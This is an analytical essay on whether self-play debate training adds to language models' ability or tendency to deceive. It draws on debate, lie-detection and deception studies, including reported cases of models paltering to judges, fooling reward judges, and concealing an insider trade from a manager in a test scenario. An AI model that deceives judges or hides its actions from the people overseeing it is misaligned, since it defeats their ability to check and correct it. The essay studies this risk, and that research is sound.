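# Whether self-play debate adds to the deceptive ability that language models already have

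## Self-play debate and the worry that it teaches models to lie

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue over a question, a judge decides which copy won, and training rewards the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the idea. A judge may miss the flaw in a plausible answer but recognise it once an opponent has pointed it out, and debate gives the opponent a reason to look for it. The judge can be a person, though in most experiments it is a weaker model.

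A debate judge rewards whatever persuades it, which can include false arguments. Some researchers therefore worry that training a model to win debates makes it better at deceiving, or more inclined to deceive. Others think that capable models can already deceive well and that debate adds little. The answer has some practical importance. Irving told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that the leading AI companies all plan to rely partly on models to help supervise models. He also said that current models perform badly after a couple of turns of adversarial debate.

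### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Its developers feed it an enormous quantity of writing, and at each point it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. They then adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the real continuation slightly more probable. To predict all kinds of writing well, the model has to learn many facts and the styles of many kinds of writer. A base model will continue a text in the style it began in, whether it is an encyclopaedia entry or a swindler's letter.

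Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a debater. Some of it is imitation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) took a small instruction-following model and trained it to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters before introducing any debate reward. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a more direct route from text prediction to debate. On either route, the model knows a lot about the world and how people argue before its first debate.

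The rest of post-training uses a reward, a number that scores the model's output. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and an update to its weights makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score for a maths problem can come from an answer key, but a judge has to score questions that don't have one. The update depends only on the score, so if a wrong answer fools the judge, training reinforces it just as it would a right one.

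### One debate, from question to weight update

In one of the debates that Arnesen and colleagues ran, two copies of a model argue over why a family in a short story is travelling through space together. Both copies can read the story, but the only parts of it the judge sees are the passages they quote. One copy argues that the family are missionaries out to colonise new planets, and quotes a character who talks about building up a community. The other argues that they want to make money, and quotes a grandfather on his hundred million dollars. Each copy then attacks the other's reading, and the judge picks a winner and gives its confidence.

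How that confidence becomes a change in the model is easiest to see in the code printed in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, which used the same collection of reading questions. The judge produces a raw score, called a logit, for each answer. Write these as L(A) and L(B). Leaving out a bonus for general quality, which turned out to be unnecessary, the rewards are:

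reward for debater A = L(A) − L(B)

reward for debater B = L(B) − L(A)

The difference between the logits is the logarithm of the judge's odds. If the judge puts 75% on answer A, debater A gets a reward of ln 3, about 1.1, and debater B gets a penalty of the same size. At 95%, the reward and penalty are about 2.9, so a debater always gains by making the judge more confident in that debater's answer.

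Those two lines don't include the correct answer. In one version of the experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained the judge with the answer key, so the correct answers could influence the debaters indirectly. The debaters' reward still depended only on the judge's verdict.

Both arguments then become training data for the same model. Training makes the winning argument more probable as a response to the prompt that asked for it, and the losing one less probable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) also train one model on both roles, splitting each batch roughly in half between them. Their Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studies reinforcement learning with a model as judge.

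Sharing weights between the debaters has a safety benefit. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, and two copies of one model should be about equally strong. The drawback is that anything the model learns from arguing the false side is stored in the same network it uses for everything else. Different prompts elicit the different roles, so the habits might stay separate, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

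### Who earns reward for a falsehood

Experimenters have used more than one set of rules for who argues what, and the choice matters a good deal here.

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own positions. Both see the question and state an answer, which may be the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Because debaters choose what to argue, they earn reward for a falsehood only if they choose to tell one and aren't caught.

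With assigned sides, one copy has to defend the wrong answer in every debate. Arnesen and colleagues gave one debater the correct answer and the other the wrong answer that human annotators had marked as the best distractor. Half of the model's debating is then a case for something untrue, and it earns reward whenever that case convinces the judge. (This is not yet lying in the full sense, which also requires believing the claim to be false, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* notes.)

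In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman says that this format does not immediately lead debaters to make things up, because they can present evidence. In Anthropic's version, a program checks every quotation against the story and marks the genuine ones for the judge. This should deal with fabricated quotations, but it does much less about genuine quotations that give a false impression, which are the kind most useful to a debater who has to defend the wrong answer.

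Kenton and colleagues use a third format, generator and critic. Alice, the generator, solves a maths problem, and Bob, the critic, argues that her solution is wrong. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Each player's score is the fraction of votes they win, so if Alice wins six of the eight, she scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25. When Alice is right, Bob scores only from votes the judge gets wrong, even though nobody gave him a false claim to defend.

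Bob's incentive to mislead therefore grows as Alice improves. The model reached about 75% accuracy on held-out problems, and at that level Bob attacks a correct answer in roughly three out of four debates. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode that instruction.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that he may lie. They argue that the protocol still works correctly if he does, because developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the exchange. That is a fair reply provided the lying stays in Bob's role. But Alice runs on the same weights as Bob, and developers keep those weights when they discard his turns.

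### What the 2018 proposal says about lying

Irving and colleagues anticipated this worry. In section 4.2, "No one is forced to lie", they explain that players in their game choose what to argue for, unlike participants in legal argument or competitive debating. They also write that no adversary is rewarded for fooling the human and that "we are not explicitly training agents for deception".

Letting debaters choose which answer to defend removes the explicit instruction to lie, but a lie that convinces the judge still wins, because only the verdict counts. Lying is supposed to be a losing strategy because of the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper says that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

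Irving explained the mechanism in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Suppose two experts debate what quantum computers can do before a judge who doesn't know the field. A debater who misstates a textbook definition loses at once, because the opponent can point to Wikipedia. A dishonest debater therefore has to stay close to the truth, while the honest one keeps asking for specifics, such as which algorithm is meant, until the lie comes down to something the judge can check. If this always works, a debater never gains by lying. If it works only most of the time, training reinforces the subtle lies that go undetected.

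Irving and colleagues expect both players to tell the truth at equilibrium, the point where neither could do better by changing strategy. They acknowledge that real training may stop short of that point or circle around it. Both agents might become honest, forget how to catch lies, and then lose for a while to a copy that has gone back to lying. They add that a losing debater has reason to gamble, and that misleading the judge is one way to do so.

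Their own experiment did assign the roles. One player argued for the true label of a handwritten digit and the other for a false label, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a weak image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, whereas the classifier was right only 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. This is decent evidence that honesty has an advantage in that small game, but the experiment can't show what practice at lying does to a model, because both players were search procedures that learned nothing from one game to the next.

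The bluntest passage comes later, in section 5.10, under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" The authors concede that training for maximum convincingness "sounds similar to training for deception". They consider an obvious repair, which is to reward both debaters when both are honest, and reject it. Nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and two debaters who no longer compete could settle on a consistent pair of lies. Then comes their reply to the worry: the problem is not unique to debate, because "standard RL agents can already learn to fool their reward functions". (RL is reinforcement learning.)

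This is an early form of the skeptical position. Irving and colleagues say that the usual alternative to debate also risks teaching models to lie. They do not claim that debate is free of this risk, so the question becomes how much risk it adds.

The reply had little support when it was made in 2018. The usual example at the time was an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. It had exploited a scoring rule, and anyone watching would have seen that something was wrong. That is different from persuading a judge to believe something false. Later evidence supports the reply better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in every setup they tried, a single model trained on a judge's reward, without debate, learned to fool the judge.

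On the podcast AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan asked Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, whether strong debaters would come up with arguments that people wrongly find convincing. Barnes agreed that this was "definitely a problem". She thought it also applied to some extent to a rival method, though that method had a better chance of avoiding it by luck. She expected better rules to fix much of the problem. For example, a judge could question a saved copy of a debater from earlier in the debate, which cannot adjust its story to what came later. She was still not confident that everything would turn out fine.

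### The two positions

Nobody quoted above states either side of the dispute in full, so the two statements below are composites. The skeptical one combines the 2018 comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning with a newer claim about what language models can do before debate training. The opposing one combines the unease that Irving and colleagues admit to and Filan voiced with a claim about the characters a model can take on.

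The skeptical position is that debate training adds little to models' ability to deceive, because capable language models can already deceive, and a model that can tell true from false has most of what it needs to argue convincingly for false claims. On this view, developers who gave up debate and trained a single model against the same judge would face much the same risk.

The counter-view is that training can change how often and how well a model deceives, even if it already has the ability. Rewarding a model for winning from the false side may make it more likely to simulate a deceptive persona (a character with its own traits and aims) in ordinary use, and may make that persona more skilled. Each time deception fools the judge, the reward reinforces it.

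## What deceptive competence is, and what marginal risk means

The claims that models can already lie and that debate makes them lie could both be right, because the first is about what a model can do and the second is mostly about what it will do. To tell whether they conflict, we need to define lying and deceiving, and we need a way to compare a debate-trained model with whatever its developers would have built instead.

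### Lying, deceiving and bullshitting

Philosophers disagree about what lying is, but most start from the traditional definition. Under that definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out, you lie if you tell someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. An honest mistake is therefore not a lie, but a true statement can be one if the speaker believes it is false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, even though what he led the interrogators to believe was true.

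A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but an attempt to deceive counts as deception only if it succeeds. Deception also doesn't require a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering. A debater who picks a genuine quotation to mislead the judge is also paltering.

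Fallis (2010) notes in *Lying and Deception* that several philosophers now deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. One of them, Thomas Carson, requires instead that the speaker vouch for the statement's truth. On his account, two hardened negotiators who misstate their best price aren't lying, because each knows that the other does it too. The judge in a debate with assigned sides normally knows that one debater has to defend a wrong answer, so that debater might not be lying either. The judge can still end up believing the wrong answer, so for questions of risk it makes more sense to measure deception than lying.

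Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1988) distinguishes bullshit from both honesty and lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true and hides this indifference. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who talks at length about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the crowd to see a patriot and isn't trying to plant false beliefs about American history. Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater threat to the truth than lying, because people who indulge in it too much may stop paying attention to how things are.

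That claim is about people and may not apply to models. But if anything, a reward that depends only on the judge's verdict encourages indifference to the truth more directly than it encourages lying.

### Five abilities inside "can already lie"

Someone who says a model can already lie might mean any of five abilities. Suppose a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

- It can represent the truth. Something in its workings marks Canberra as the answer, and it says "Canberra" when it has no reason to say anything else.
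- It can state a falsehood on request. If a user tells it to answer "Sydney", it does.
- It can choose a falsehood because the falsehood serves an aim. Given a goal that a mistaken listener would help along, it works out for itself that "Sydney" is the thing to say.
- It can keep the falsehood up under questioning. If someone asks where the parliament sits, its answer fits the Sydney story.
- It can do all this unasked, when no user or prompt has called for deception.

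Deceptive competence is how well a model, when set to do so, can make a given judge believe something the model represents as false. Deceptive propensity is how often a model deceives when nobody has asked it to. Everything on this list is part of competence except acting unasked, which is part of propensity.

A model can have some of these abilities without the others. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lying on request by taking trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt and asking them again under a prompt that induces lying. Half of those prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged, which is a further demand. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a model that lied but did not stick to its lie. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question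 about viruses, said that the right answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that this was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan.

It is harder to tell whether a model chose a falsehood for a reason or produced it by reflex. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand what its owner will think, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it whines just the same when the owner is plainly sceptical, reflex is the better explanation. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

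Debate training could teach a model to work out what a particular judge will fall for, or it could give the model habits that happened to win debates. Those habits would probably transfer badly to a judge with different weaknesses, whereas a model that reasons about its audience could adapt.

Published measures often track competence and not propensity, even when their names suggest otherwise. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines a model's probability of lying as

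P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is the chance that the model fails to tell the truth when it has an instruction or incentive to lie. A high value is evidence of competence, and also of obedience, but it doesn't show how often the model would deceive without the instruction or incentive. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, try to measure that propensity with harmless prompts that give the model no reason to deceive. They require evidence of deceptive intention as well as deceptive behaviour, and that evidence is very hard to get.

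### Hard cases

A debater arguing for the wrong answer may believe it, in which case it isn't lying. A debater arguing for the right answer may believe that answer is wrong, in which case it is trying to deceive even though what it says is true, like the prisoner in Sartre's "The Wall". Counting every win for a wrong answer as a successful lie would wrongly include the first case and miss the second.

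The experiments in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether models argue more persuasively for what they believe. The experimenters asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145. In the debates that followed, models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If the same holds for factual questions, a debater that sincerely believes a falsehood could mislead a judge more effectively than one that is lying, without any deceptive competence.

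A critic can also bluff. Suppose Bob, the critic, says that Alice's solution goes wrong at step four, but he hasn't checked that step. He has no belief about whether it contains a mistake, so he isn't lying by the traditional definition. Some philosophers would still call him a liar, because he asserts something he doesn't believe. Frankfurt's account seems to me to fit better. It puts bluffing close to bullshit, because both have more to do with faking something than with saying something false, and Bob is pretending that he checked step four.

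Bluffing also doesn't count as deceptive competence, which requires the model to represent its claim as false. It is still judge exploitation, because Bob wins reward through the judge's errors. A bluffer needs to know only what the judge will accept, not what is true. This is a problem for the skeptical argument that a model which knows the truth already has most of what it needs to lie.

A base model that writes a swindler's dialogue produces many false statements, but it isn't lying to anyone, just as a novelist isn't. Smith and colleagues also compare models to authors and actors, and show how hard the comparison is to apply to a chat model. They took a prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, in which the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks whether some classified documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in the style of a thriller, in which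 the agent snapped to attention, kept a calm face, and assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini took the scene to be real.

A model that writes a swindler's dialogue for a fictional scene may be showing a real skill at deception. Someone could paste the dialogue into an email and use it to empty a stranger's bank account, though the intention to deceive would be the sender's. The dialogue is therefore some evidence that the model is competent at deception, but almost no evidence of how often it would deceive in ordinary use.

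In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes the most extreme case, a system that only flips two coins. One coin determines whether it says it will or will not trade on insider information, and the other whether it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the result is "will trade" and "will not admit", which looks like deceit even though the system has none of the five abilities.

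A definition based only on outputs would still count this system as deceptive 25% of the time. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) deliberately uses this type of definition, covering output that misrepresents reality or appears strategically misleading, without assuming anything about what the model believes. That is reasonable if the goal is to catch harmful output, because a false report does the same damage whatever produced it. But it is a poor guide to how a system will behave when circumstances change, because it also covers systems like this one, whose coin flips don't depend on whether the user would be fooled.

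### Shkolnikov's four misattributions

Shkolnikov thinks researchers often read too much into deceptive-looking output, and names four mistakes they make. Tests of each mistake used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

*Deferred commitment* means treating a model's later report as proof that it had made a choice earlier. Shkolnikov told a model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which one it had chosen. The answers were spread across the ten options, but every run was identical up to that question, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When the prompt itself set the secret option, the model gave that option about 99.9% probability. So models can keep a secret, but in the original game the model had none to lie about.

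*Selection misattribution* means treating the output as the answer the model favoured. Once a model has scored the possible next words, a separate step usually picks one partly at random. Shkolnikov gave models records such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked whether there were more than five. In most cases the settings for that step ruled out the false answer. In the rest, about one answer in five was false, including some where the model had scored the true answer higher.

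*Utility misattribution* means treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributes to the preference. To test for this, Shkolnikov used a scenario in which a trading agent, Alpha, acts on an insider tip and then has to tell its manager, Amy, whether it had non-public information. In some versions, Amy already knows that it did. With positively framed questions, Gemma's preference for concealment was 59 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know, and Qwen's was 25 points higher. With negatively framed questions, the differences were only 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen. This is decent evidence that the models respond to whether a lie could work, although the size of the effect depends heavily on how the question is worded.

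*Emergence misattribution* means concluding from a model's deception in a new setting that the model came up with the deceptive strategy or aim by itself. In one version of the trading scenario, the prompt gave Alpha the goal of protecting its gains and stated that an honest report would forfeit them. In another, the prompt also supplied the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the goal alone did not lead the models to the same strategy.

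The same reasoning applies to abilities that appear as models grow. Shkolnikov discusses work by Thilo Hagendorff, who found that newer models do much better on deception tasks than older ones. The prompts in those tasks give the model a goal it can reach only by deceiving. Shkolnikov argues that the improvement is evidence of greater ability, but not evidence that the aim to deceive arose in the model, because the experimenter supplied that aim.

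People on both sides of the dispute over debate training can mistake the ability to deceive for an aim to deceive. Those who doubt that debate adds risk may cite high scores on deception tasks, which don't show that models already have deceptive aims. Opponents of debate may point to a debater's skilful lie, but the prompt told the debater to win, so the lie doesn't show that training gave it an aim it will pursue elsewhere.

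Shkolnikov's standard for a model having an aim of its own is very demanding. Everything a language model does comes from its training and its input, apart from some randomness, and Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that meets the standard. The dispute about debate doesn't depend on this standard, because the worry is that training will supply the aim, and an aim from training can do as much harm as one that arose in some other way. The relevant question is whether the model still acts on the aim when the prompt doesn't mention it.

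### Why scoring a lie takes evidence of belief

An experimenter has to know what a speaker believes to label a statement a lie. Smith and colleagues argue that this requirement is the main obstacle to studying strategic deception in models. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour.

We know roughly what an animal such as a dog wants, so we can infer fairly well what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its goals and its beliefs, so its behaviour fits many explanations. We can see when a person's actions contradict their words, but a model that only chats takes no actions we could compare with what it says. If it contradicts itself, we have no obvious way to tell which statement reflects its belief.

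Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop saying so. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always worked after the MASK prompts.

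One response is to study something simpler than deception. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, and sets aside whether the model intends to mislead. It accepts any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a claim. The conversation may contain clear evidence that the claim is true, such as the result of a search the model has just run. The model may make the claim once the experimenter removes any pressure to say the opposite. Or the model may have done well in training that required learning the claim.

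In the debate about the family travelling through space, the story makes clear what the grandfather said about his money, but it is less clear about why the family is travelling. An experimenter could ask the model that question before assigning it a side, and treat the answer as its belief. This takes little effort and is much better than relying on the answer key. But the model's belief may change once it has a side to defend, and asking again afterwards may not reveal what it believed while debating. Wu and colleagues tried to uncover a model's real belief with an easier follow-up question, but Shkolnikov objects that the reply shows only what the model favours after hearing the easier question.

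Training a model to lie doesn't solve the problem either. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models built with hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that these models held beliefs that contradicted their supposed lies.

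The experimenters therefore built 13 models of their own whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief, and tested lie detectors on them. Three detectors that don't read this reasoning had median accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A judge model that did read it reached 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the experimenters had selected for beliefs that show up in the reasoning. This circularity is hard to escape, because proving that a model is lying requires detecting its real belief, so you can only test detectors on lies that you already know how to detect.

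Detectors have since improved. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One denial was a lie and the other was true, and a classifier based on the models' internal activity distinguished them almost perfectly. The experimenters knew which denial was the lie because they knew how each model had acquired its goal, but nobody knows how a debater acquired a belief that it picked up by chance.

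### Measuring marginal risk

Even a perfect lie detector would not tell us whether debate training is dangerous. For that we need to know how much harm a model's deception is likely to do, and how much it would have done without debate. A simple formula for the first part is

risk = chance of trying × chance of success × harm

The chance that a model tries to deceive someone is its deceptive propensity. The chance that it succeeds depends on its competence and on who it is trying to deceive. The harm is whatever follows when a deception works.

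Marginal risk is then a difference:

marginal risk = risk with debate training − risk with a named alternative

The marginal risk of debate training depends heavily on what developers would have done instead. Suppose, for illustration, that a model successfully deceives someone in 6 of every 10,000 conversations before debate training and in 60 afterward. Compared with the model before debate training, debate has added 54 deceptions. But without debate, the developers might have trained a single model against the same judge. If that model would have reached 50, debate has added only 10, and if it would have reached 80, debate has prevented 20.

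The skeptical position uses both baselines. The claim that capable models can already deceive compares a debater with the model it started as, while the claim that giving up debate wouldn't help compares it with a model trained some other way. Evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to the other.

The formula also shows how much existing competence can limit the risk. Suppose a model tries to deceive in 0.1% of conversations and succeeds in 60% of its attempts, and the harm per success stays constant. Training could make the model succeed in every attempt, try in 1% of conversations, or both.

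| Per 10,000 conversations | Attempts | Successes | Failures | Risk compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perfect skill | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.67 times |
| Ten times the attempts | 100 | 60 | 40 | 10 times |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 0 | 16.7 times |

The skeptic is right that if an attempt at deception already succeeds with probability *s*, more skill can multiply the risk by at most 1/*s*, which is 1.67 here. But the risk also depends on how often the model attempts deception. High competence doesn't limit that rate, which could rise tenfold from a level that most tests would have difficulty detecting.

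How much more skill could add to a model's success at deception depends on the audience. A model that fools a weak judge 60% of the time might fool a careful auditor only 5% of the time. Against the auditor, more skill could raise the success rate by up to a factor of twenty, so skeptics who say that deceptive competence is already high need to specify the audience.

The factors can also affect one another. A model that chooses its lies for a purpose may lie more often once it has learned that lying works, so better skill could raise both how often it tries and how often it succeeds. It might also attempt deceptions that do more harm. Failed lies are useful to developers because somebody may catch them. In the example, perfect skill adds only four successful deceptions per 10,000 conversations, but it also removes the four failures that might have led someone to investigate.

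## The argument that a model able to track truth is able to deceive

Skeptics who say that debate adds little need a reason to expect high deceptive competence in a model that nobody has trained to debate. One reason is that persuasive honesty and persuasive lying seem to take much the same abilities. The argument has four steps:

1. To argue well for true answers, a debater has to represent what is true.
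2. It also has to predict what the judge will come to believe.
3. A liar needs the same two things and the opposite aim.
4. So training a model to be a good honest debater gives it the means to deceive.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, describes a study in which GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy theories. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 128 of its claims and rated 99.2% true and none false. The researchers partly credited its success to its familiarity with obscure versions of the theories. The same knowledge of the facts and of what listeners believe would also be useful for talking people into a conspiracy theory.

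The claims about truth and about the judge mostly hold up. The claim that a liar needs nothing else is much weaker.

### Does a good debater have to know the truth?

In the 2018 proposal, a debater more or less has to know the truth to win. Debaters choose their own answers, so one that doesn't know the truth will often choose a wrong answer and face an opponent that can show why it is wrong. The generator in Kenton and colleagues' format also has to solve the maths problem.

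A debater assigned a side can argue with less ability to track truth, because it only has to find support for the answer it was given. A model that doesn't know why the family in the short story is travelling through space could still find and quote the grandfather's remark about his hundred million dollars.

The digit experiment that Irving and colleagues ran is an extreme case of one ability serving both honesty and deception. Before each move, a player simulated 10,000 continuations of the game, used the judge to score where each one ended, and favoured pixels that moved the judge towards its own label. The honest player and the liar ran the same search with different labels, and neither represented anything about the truth beyond the label it had to defend.

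Skeptics can reply that a capable language model has learned a great deal before its first debate, so it doesn't matter whether debating requires that knowledge. That seems right for trivia and school maths. But developers want to use debate on questions whose answers people can't easily check. On some of those, a model may have decent arguments for both answers and no settled belief, in which case it can't deceive by arguing for the opposite of what it believes.

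### Predicting what the judge will believe

Deceiving someone on purpose means planning for them to hold a false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes this point from developmental psychology, which calls the ability to represent what others think "theory of mind".

Thilo Hagendorff's experiments, which Jones and Bergen also review, show how much this ability can matter. When GPT-4 had to respond to a burglar looking for an expensive item, it sent the burglar to the wrong room almost every time. When the prompt suggested that the burglar would expect a lie, the best trick was to allow for that expectation, and GPT-4 did so less than 20% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning and prompts that encouraged scheming raised this rate to around 60%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do well on both versions. But GPT-4 had the item's location in both, so ignorance of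 the truth can't explain the drop.

Models without debate training already adjust to their audience. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* gave models a description of a judge whose views clashed with the model's own, such as a vindictive person who approves of vigilante justice, and let the models choose which side to defend. They often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they weren't given the description.

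However, an honest debater needs to know what would make the truth clear to a judge, while a liar needs to know where the judge goes wrong. In the digit game, for example, the successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because players could reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has a line, but the rules didn't allow it.

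A skeptic might answer that an honest debater also has to know the judge's weaknesses, because its opponent will try to exploit them. This is a good point, but it counts against the skeptical position, since a model that learns to answer questions truthfully from an answer key has no opponent to anticipate. If debating teaches a model which falsehoods a judge will accept, it has added to the model's ability to deceive, even if the model always argued the honest side.

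### Lying by inversion

The argument works best on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model gets the answer right 95% of the time. If a user tells it to lie, it can work out the answer and state the opposite, which will be false 95% of the time and accidentally true the other 5%. The model only has to be able to follow the instruction to do this, so it needs no practice at lying.

Stating a falsehood gets easier as the number of options grows. If a model has accuracy *a* on questions with *k* options, and picks at random among the options it thinks are wrong, then

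P(false answer) = *a* + (1 − *a*)(*k* − 2)/(*k* − 1)

When the model knows the answer, every other option is false. When it is mistaken, one of the other *k* − 1 options is true. With two options the formula gives *a*, or 95%. With four it gives 98.3%, so this model would be more reliable at getting the answer wrong than at getting it right.

A 2023 experiment by Hofstätter, Ward and colleagues produced behaviour of roughly this kind. They trained models of several sizes to give answers that a judge with systematically wrong beliefs about fruit would accept. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* reports that GPT-3.5, after reading that apples have low potassium, said that apples are known for high potassium. When it had read that apples have high potassium and was asked whether they have low potassium, it correctly answered "No", but then contradicted itself in the same sentence by adding that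 apples are not a good source of potassium.

Inversion barely helps a debater with an assigned side, because the prompt already supplies the false answer. The debater still has to make a better case for that answer than its opponent makes against it. Inversion is more dangerous when a user asks a chatbot whether a mushroom is safe to eat, trusts the reply and asks nothing else.

Writing a deceptive explanation takes more than inverting a correct answer, but a liar may still not need to know much if the reader can't reply. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception* (2024), models wrote deceptive explanations for answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and other models read them. GPT-3.5's score fell drastically, even when the explanations came from the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters. More capable models were only slightly better at resisting the deception. These are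 old models too, but they show that a liar can fool a more capable listener with a single message, so knowing more than the listener helps but isn't always necessary.

### Keeping a lie going under questioning

A liar who has to answer questions must do more than choose a false answer. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two people can see a photograph and the judge can't. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat, and Bob has to say it shows a dog.

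Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice points out that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to explain that too, and the argument narrows to one pixel that he can't explain away, which Alice reveals to the judge.

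Bob knew that the animal was a cat, and he knew what the judge could and couldn't see. He still had to invent something green that might be near a dog and that fit every part of the picture Alice might mention next, while Alice only had to look at the picture. When Irving and colleagues played the game informally, they found lying extremely difficult once the players knew what they were doing.

A toy calculation shows how this difficulty grows over repeated questioning. Suppose that in each round the judge catches a liar 10% of the time and wrongly faults a truthful speaker 2% of the time. If the rounds are independent, a speaker with a chance *c* of being faulted in each round gets through *n* rounds without being faulted with probability (1 − *c*)ⁿ. After ten rounds, 35% of liars and 82% of truthful speakers remain unfaulted. The table also includes a practised liar, whom the judge catches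 in only 5% of rounds.

| Rounds | Unpractised liar | Practised liar | Truthful speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 94% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 67% |

The two liars know the same facts. Practice makes little difference in one round, but over ten rounds it raises the chance of survival from 35% to 60%. Even perfect skill could multiply the unpracticed liar's chance of survival by at most about 1.1 in one round and 2.9 over ten. So it is plausible that a truthful model is already about as good at lying as it could be when it gives a single answer, but much less plausible when it faces a long cross-examination.

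Real rounds are unlikely to be independent. Each new lie gives the questioner something else to test, so a liar's chance of being caught may rise as the exchange goes on. If it starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a round, only 21% of liars get through ten rounds without being caught. But a liar can also stay vague, or a judge can lose track of what each side said earlier, which would make lies harder to catch.

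The digit game gives some evidence that having to commit to one lie makes a liar less likely to win. In one version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could adapt as the game went on. In the other, it had to name its false digit at the start. This requirement cut the liar's wins from 25.6% to 11.1% with six pixels, and from 40.3% to 14.8% with four. The liar had the same search and the same access to the judge in both versions, and in the stricter one Irving and colleagues gave it the best result from nine possible lies.

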